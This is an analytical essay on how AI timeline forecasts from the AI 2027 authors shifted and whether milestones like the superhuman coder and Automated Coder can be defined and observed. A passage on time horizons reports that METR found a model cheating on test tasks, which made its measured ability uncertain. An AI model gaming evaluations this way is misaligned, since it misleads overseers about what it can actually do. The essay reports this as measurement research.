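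The forecasters also complained that the *Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* had implied they were once confident of a milestone in 2027. Their other complaint was that several newspapers had presented the dates on the model's website as Kokotajlo's, when the site was showing results with Lifland's settings. A note at the top left of the page explained this, but the forecasters changed the default to Kokotajlo's settings to reduce confusion. They also stressed that they still thought AGI might come soon, which is hard to reconcile with TechCentral.ie's suggestion that the change in dates "sidelines speculation" about when AI might cause human extinction.

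The forecasters are right that subtracting 2027 from a date in the early 2030s overstates the change. That gives a delay of four or five years, while Kokotajlo's AGI median had moved about two and a half. But they had put the year in the title, and the note explaining that it was a modal year went up more than seven months after publication. Even Lifland was relaxed about the term on AXRP in August 2026, saying that people could debate whether the scenario's timeline meant "the median or the mode or whatever". He said that he and his co-authors had tried to write down what they thought most likely on the big questions, then fill in details that they knew were individually unlikely.

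Writing a scenario one period at a time can produce a story that is faster than the most likely one. Suppose a story has two stages, and each has a 40% chance of taking one year, a 30% chance of taking two and a 30% chance of taking three. An author who picks the most likely length for each stage finishes after two years. That total has only a 16% chance, while the most likely total, four years, has a 33% chance. *AI 2027* was written one period at a time, so it may be too fast for this reason. The risk is smaller for the superhuman coder, because simulations that add up the whole range of possibilities also had 2027 among the most likely years.

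### Moving the goalposts

When the group replaced its main milestone with the AC, the change made its forecast look better by hiding part of the delay, as the forecasters themselves pointed out. The later shift of attention to the SAR had the opposite effect, because an SAR comes later than an AC, which makes the November acceleration look smaller than it was. Neither change was protecting a failed prediction, since 2027 hadn't started and the original prediction could still come true.

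Criticism of the November announcement's wording is fairer. Its title promised an intelligence explosion "in 2027 After All", and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) opened with Kokotajlo's version of the line. "After all" suggests that the group once predicted 2027 and then gave it up, a reading the group had objected to in January. The superhuman AI researcher does arrive in 2027 in the AI 2027 scenario, but under the older, stricter definition, so the forecasters had returned to 2027 with an easier milestone.

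Their main defence is that a forecaster should move in both directions as evidence comes in. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance that a milestone will arrive by the end of 2027, and a report due next week will move her forecast to either 60% or 20%. She must consider those outcomes equally likely. If she thought 60% was more likely, the average of her possible future forecasts would be above 40%, and she should already have raised her forecast. Frequent changes are therefore not a sign of bad forecasting, and someone who never changed their forecast would be ignoring the evidence.

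The same argument implies that nobody should be able to predict which way the next change will go. Kokotajlo's dates moved later four times in a row, from February 2025 to January 2026, and then earlier three times in a row. If each direction were a coin flip, seven moves would have only about an 11% chance of reversing direction at most once. This is weak evidence, because medians drift later as time passes and there are only seven moves. Still, we would expect this pattern from a forecaster who reacts too slowly to news, so that each update includes changes that should have been made earlier. That fits thezvi's complaint that many of the November updates should have come months earlier.

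In August 2026 Lifland wrote that he was glad his April 2025 forecast had put the superhuman coder at 2030 instead of his model's December 2028, because 2030 now looked more accurate. He planned to move the new model's dates later too, but by less, because he trusted it more. Less than three months later he expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If he is right, the old model's December 2028 will probably turn out to be more accurate than his 2030.

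## Whether the milestone is well defined and could be observed

To judge whether 2028 or 2030 was the better forecast, people must be able to tell when the milestone has arrived. This requires a clear definition and a way for the company's staff, or preferably outsiders, to check whether a system meets it. The superhuman coder (SC) has a fairly precise definition, but only people with access to a company's internal records could apply it. The Automated Coder (AC) is easier to explain, but even the company's own staff would struggle to say when they had one.

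### What the superhuman coder's numbers leave open

In the introduction to the scenario, the AI Futures Project complained that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague" and tried to be more concrete. The SC definition accordingly sets numbers for chips, copies and speed. A company's managers know how many chips and engineers they have. They could time one agent on a sample of tasks, measure the computing power it uses and work out how many copies would fit on 5% of their chips.

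The company wouldn't have to run all those copies, because Lifland and Jurkovic require only that it "could run" them. This makes the milestone easier to check from inside the company but harder from outside. A company could have a superhuman coder for months while using its chips for something else, and nobody watching its products or hiring would notice. The calculation also assumes that each of thousands of agents gets as much done as one agent working alone, and the only way to test that is to run them.

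Whether an AI meets the speed requirement can depend on how its speedups are averaged. Suppose ten tasks would each take the best engineer ten hours, and an AI does nine of them 40 times as fast and the last one 5 times as fast. The average of the ten speedups is 36.5, which is above the required 30. But the AI needs 4.25 hours for work that takes the engineer 100, so overall it is only 23.5 times as fast, which is below 30. Lifland and Jurkovic explain the 30 as tasks taking 30 times less time, which suggests the second calculation. That calculation gives a much lower result for an AI that is relatively slow at a few tasks, and they expected AIs to be uneven.

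Coding is also hard to separate from deciding what to code. Turning a written specification into a program is clearly coding, but finding out why a training run got worse is harder to classify because the engineer has to decide which explanations to test first. Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's post on easily checked tasks, says that in his experience this kind of judgement is often the main bottleneck in loosely specified software tasks. A company that counted only well-specified work would reach the milestone earlier than one that counted everything its engineers do.

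Lifland and Jurkovic evidently meant the broader kind of work, since the gaps they list include working without tests. The forecasters' estimates for that gap range from 3 to 18 months, which is roughly how much earlier the date would be if only tasks with tests counted.

People outside the company couldn't do any of these calculations because they don't know how many chips it has, how it divides them or how long its best engineer takes on a given task.

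### A choice that no company will face

The definition of an AC depends on whether a company would rather fire its engineers or give up AI for coding. No company will ever have to make that choice, because it can keep both, so no observable event would show that the milestone has been reached. Managers could say in a survey which they would choose, but their answers would also depend on severance costs, morale and the secrets departing engineers might take.

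The AI Futures Project has also changed its wording. In April 2026 it described a company that would rather lay off its engineers than stop using AI for "software engineering", but in August it wrote "coding" instead. Software engineering also includes design, review and planning, so under the August wording a company that kept its engineers could still use AI for those tasks. It would lose less by giving up AI for coding alone, so the August milestone is somewhat harder to reach, although the forecasters treat the two as the same.

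The human baseline can also fall over time. The December 2025 version of the definition asks whether the AI would get as much coding done as the human coders would without AI. As AI writes more of a company's code, the company's engineers get out of practice and understand less of the codebase. Suppose the staff could do 100 units of work a month without AI in 2024 but only 70 in 2027. An AI that does 80 units would meet the 2027 standard but not the 2024 one, so a company could gain an AC partly because its engineers had got worse. The forecasters had dealt with a similar problem for the SC by fixing the headcount at what they would have projected in 2025.

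An AI could meet the definition of an AC while engineers still contributed to coding, although the AI Futures Project described the AC in December as "full automation of coding". This is because the definition compares AI alone with people alone. Suppose engineers with AI get 20 units of coding done in the time they would need for one unit without it, which is Kokotajlo's estimate for the moment an AC arrives. An AI that does one unit on its own in that time matches the unaided engineers and qualifies. If the company then dismissed its engineers, it would lose 95% of its coding output.

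The loss would probably be smaller in the forecasters' model, because an AI counts as a superhuman coder there only once it can do every coding task, and by then it is very fast at most of them. The gloss fits the model, but someone who read only the definition could reasonably imagine a company that still depends heavily on its engineers.

People mix up these milestones. FutureSearch's chart of how the forecasts had moved by April 2026 labels every median "Superhuman Coder", though its latest figures come from an update that forecast the Automated Coder. A reader commenting on the December model on the AI Futures Project's blog wrote that, judging by posts on X, the Automated Coder had already arrived with Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Code.

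Lifland and colleagues' definition of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) has the same difficulty. It compares a SAR with a team of the world's best researchers that nobody has ever assembled, whereas an AC is at least compared with a staff that exists.

### Time horizons at the edge of the test

Nobody can observe the milestone directly, so the forecasters rely on proxies such as the time horizon, which METR measures with tests. But in August the AI Futures Project wrote that it was "even unclear whether any finite value would" correspond to an AC.

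Lifland's required horizon of 125 work-years is 250,000 hours, about 14 doublings beyond 16 hours, the point above which METR distrusts its own measurements. Nobody could time a person on a task that long, so judging whether an AI had reached that horizon would require extrapolation.

Cheating makes the measurement uncertain well before that. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model had cheated. The highest figure is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest, or about a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. Only the lowest figure falls within the range METR trusts.

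Counting every cheat as a failure probably understates a model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task may still have been able to do it honestly. But this strict count is more relevant for dating an AC, because a company can't replace its engineers with a coder that fakes results.

It is also unclear what makes a task long. A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog gave the example of moving one-kilogram blocks one metre each. Adding blocks can make this task arbitrarily long, so the physicist argued that an infinite horizon would require infinite energy. Another reader replied that an infinite horizon only means being able to do things that people couldn't do in any amount of time, just as people can do things that a field mouse never could.

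The two readers had different kinds of long task in mind. Some tasks are long because they contain many pieces, and others because they need an insight that takes years to find. The same AI would get very different horizons depending on which kind made up most of a set of very long tasks.

### Easily checked tasks

Greenblatt's post gives the best evidence of how much the 50% horizon depends on the kind of task. He considered large software tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check and need few new ideas, such as writing a drop-in replacement for an existing program. In early 2026 he estimated that public models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on these tasks. He put this at about 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks, up from the 4 times he had expected, and thought well over 100 times was plausible.

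His explanation is that the AI can write its own tests and then keep improving its program until the program passes them. A wrong turn does little damage because the next test exposes it. An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose an AI makes one fatal mistake in every 1,000 hours' worth of work and never notices. Its chance of finishing a task falls to 80% at about 223 hours, or five and a half work-weeks:

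$$0.999^{223} \approx 0.8$$

If tests let it catch 99% of those mistakes, only one in every 100,000 hours does any harm:

$$0.99999^{22{,}300} \approx 0.8$$

The 80% horizon is now 22,300 hours, or about 11 work-years, even though the AI makes as many mistakes as before. Greenblatt thinks progress on these tasks is already superexponential because an AI that reliably notices and fixes its mistakes has no task length at which it must fail.

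He tried this himself with a program that coordinates several AI agents. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of work. One result came close to beating a commercial program in some respects. The code was poor, and he sometimes had to remind the agents to keep going.

He also gave the system a hard AI research task, improving something that people had already optimised well. It made as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. It was bad at finding ideas and choosing among them, and it spent much of its time on small adjustments or waiting for runs to finish.

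Little AI research is easy to check. Greenblatt's examples of easily checked work include writing a faster version of a precisely specified experiment and building simple internal tools. Speeding up a full-scale training run isn't easy to check, because checking the result takes expensive experiments.

Claude Opus 4.6 has a METR horizon of about 12 hours. He estimates that its horizon would be about 240 hours, or six work-weeks, on easily checked tasks and only four to six hours on a company's ordinary work. The difference is more than five doublings, which would take nearly two years at four months per doubling. An AC has to do the ordinary work, so a demonstration on an easily checked project is weak evidence of how close an AC is.

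This is also a problem for the forecasters' model, which puts the AC at one point on a single scale of ability. In August the AI Futures Project conceded that the idea of training compute as one number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". If AIs can be years ahead on one kind of coding and still weak on another, when they can do all of it depends on the kind they are worst at, and an average score across tasks can hide that weakness.

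### Uplift, lines of code and research taste

The forecasters trust coding uplift most as a proxy for the milestone, although they acknowledge that time horizons are easier to measure. Uplift describes people and AI working together, whereas the milestone is defined by what the AI would do without the people.

The share of code that AI writes is easier to count but harder to interpret. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in 2025 that AI would write 90% of code by that September and essentially all of it by about March 2026. Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* that the share has no clear relationship to how much useful work gets done. In autumn 2025, Anthropic staff reported speedups of only 20–40%, although he thought AI was probably writing most of the code they committed.

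A researcher might write 100 difficult lines by hand and have AI produce 900 lines for charts that she would otherwise have skipped. AI would then have written 90% of the code but saved her almost no time. The share of code written by AI could also reach 100%, its maximum, while people were still writing the specifications, reviewing the results and fixing failed attempts.

For the SAR, the forecasters need a measure of research taste. Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which found that Claude Opus 5 equalled expert humans on research-taste tasks with verifiable answers, and he took this as a reason to expect an AC sooner. But Greenblatt's results suggest that AIs do much better on tasks with verifiable answers than on the rest of a researcher's job.

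### Attempts to write checkable criteria

The 2025 forecast has careful rules only for the saturation of the benchmark RE-Bench, which Lifland and Jurkovic copied from a forecasting survey. An AI may not have advantages that the human testers lacked, and it may not cost more than people would. To set the cost limit, a judge estimates what people would charge to solve each question and adds up the lowest prices, taking as many as the number of questions the AI solved. The judge then adds the highest of those prices once for each question the AI failed.

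Suppose ten questions cost $100, $200 and so on up to $1,000, and the AI solves six. The cheapest six cost $2,100 in total, and each of the four failures adds $600, so the AI may spend up to $4,500. Two judges who followed these rules should agree on the answer.

The SC itself has no such rules. According to a footnote in the forecast, benchmarks that could resolve its predictions "don't yet exist", because an AI that good would already have saturated the relevant ones. To measure the gap for work without feedback, the forecasters recommended using METR's rating of how messy a task is, but they ran out of time to try it.

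Greenblatt went further with a forecast by Anthropic, which told the White House in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. The company described an AI that matched or exceeded Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. He translated this into three abilities:

- advancing AI research without human help, at least about as fast as people would
- doing nearly all the remote work in scientific research at any one company or laboratory, in most relevant fields
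- doing the great majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

He would count the forecast as clearly false if AIs obviously had none of these abilities by the start of July 2027. He thought employees of AI companies could judge the first ability fairly easily but would need longer to judge the others, and that outsiders might have to wait if companies kept their best models to themselves. His rule is lenient, because an AI with only one of the three abilities would leave the forecast unresolved. He also had to guess how confident Anthropic was and settled on about 50%, while his own probability was about 6%.

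The first criterion is close to the SAR, but it is easier to apply because it compares the AI with the pace of existing research instead of an imaginary team.

Greenblatt also worked out what would have to happen along the way if Anthropic were right, by compressing the *AI 2027* timeline to 60% of its length. The table compares the speedups for research engineers in his timeline with estimates that he or others made at about the same time.

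| Month | Speedup if Anthropic were right | Estimates from about that time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3x | 1.25x (Anthropic's heavy users, September) |
| March 2026 | 1.8x | 1.75x (Greenblatt, April); 4x (Anthropic's staff, April) |
| June 2026 | Almost 3x | 2x (Kokotajlo, August) |
| September 2026 | About 5x | About 12x (Anthropic's staff, October) |

The staff's figures put Anthropic well ahead of the timeline in 2026, while Greenblatt's and Kokotajlo's put it on schedule in the spring and behind by the summer. The criteria were specific and the dates have passed, but people still disagree about whether Anthropic met the criteria because nobody has measured the speedup well enough.

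Other checkpoints in his timeline can be observed without access to a company. For example, his timeline has AIs usually managing projects such as rewriting the Rust compiler from scratch in C, with similar performance, by about October or November 2026. Anyone with enough money could test this on a released model. But the task is easy to check, so success would be weak evidence about the rest of a programmer's work.

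A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog made a similar request for small, testable milestones, with a named forecaster's prediction for each and a public record of when they happened, and suggested the forecasting website Metaculus as a model. Such a record would help, but a precise question can fail to measure what the forecaster meant to predict. The scenario's biggest error by August 2026 was its forecast of how much the public would care about AI, which the forecasters had tied to a particular survey. The survey showed no change, but the forecasters thought AI was plainly more prominent than a year before and wondered whether they should have chosen a different measure.

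### A threshold without a sharp edge

Some people accept that the milestone is vague and don't think it matters much. thezvi thinks recursive self-improvement won't begin at an exact moment, but that it is still useful to name a point by which it has clearly begun. He also lists several other things that people mean by "timelines", including the time until AI has visible effects in the physical world and the time until people can no longer change the outcome. A forecaster can use an approximate AC date to help estimate those dates, just as a historian can date events from the start of the Industrial Revolution.

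The vagueness matters more when progress is slower. Suppose people who look at the same company disagree about the uplift that marks an AC, and one version of the threshold requires four times as much extra speed as another. The extra speed would have to double twice to get from the lower threshold to the higher one. That would take ten months at Kokotajlo's five months per doubling, but almost three and a half years at the pace that respondents to METR's survey expected for the coming year, one doubling in about 20 months.

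The forecasters' August medians for the AC ranged from November 2027 to January 2030, a spread of 26 months. If people could dispute whether the milestone had been reached for ten months, it would still be clear whose date was closer, but not if the dispute could last three and a half years. The defence therefore works if the forecasters are right that progress is fast. If progress is slow, AIs could write nearly all of a company's code for years while its engineers remain essential, and each side could claim that events had proved it right.

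### A test that could decide

A company could test for an AC using the December version of the definition, which compares amounts of work. The company would pick projects at random from its engineers' real work, giving more weight to projects that take up more of the engineers' time. The AI would get the same instructions as an engineer, with no human help, and could use up to 5% of the company's computing power. Engineers who would have to maintain the code would then judge it without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

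The test would have to be large, because an AC needs to handle rare hard tasks as well as common ones. If an AI succeeds at 50 projects out of 50, its failure rate could still be almost 6%, since an AI that fails that often has about a 5% chance of such a run. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 successes in a row. If each project takes one person a month, doing the same 300 for comparison would take 25 years of labour, or six weeks for a staff of 200.

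Finding a fair human comparison would be the hardest part. METR has already found that many developers refuse to work without AI. The company could use projects that its engineers finished before they had coding agents, since it has records of how long those took. But if the model was trained on the company's code, its training data might include the solutions.

An outside evaluator would have to choose the projects and see the results. METR came closest to this access at Anthropic, but cuts to its public report removed even the evidence that training compute didn't explain the acceleration, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal. A pass rate should be easier to publish than records of training compute, because it reveals little about how the company trains its models. The evaluator could also confirm that the AI had used no more than 5% of the company's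 chips without disclosing the total.

The company and the evaluator would need to agree on the pass mark beforehand. Otherwise, people could read the same findings and disagree about whether the company has met the threshold. They could disagree in the same way about Ajeya Cotra's view, quoted by thezvi, that Anthropic has reached "dramatic acceleration".
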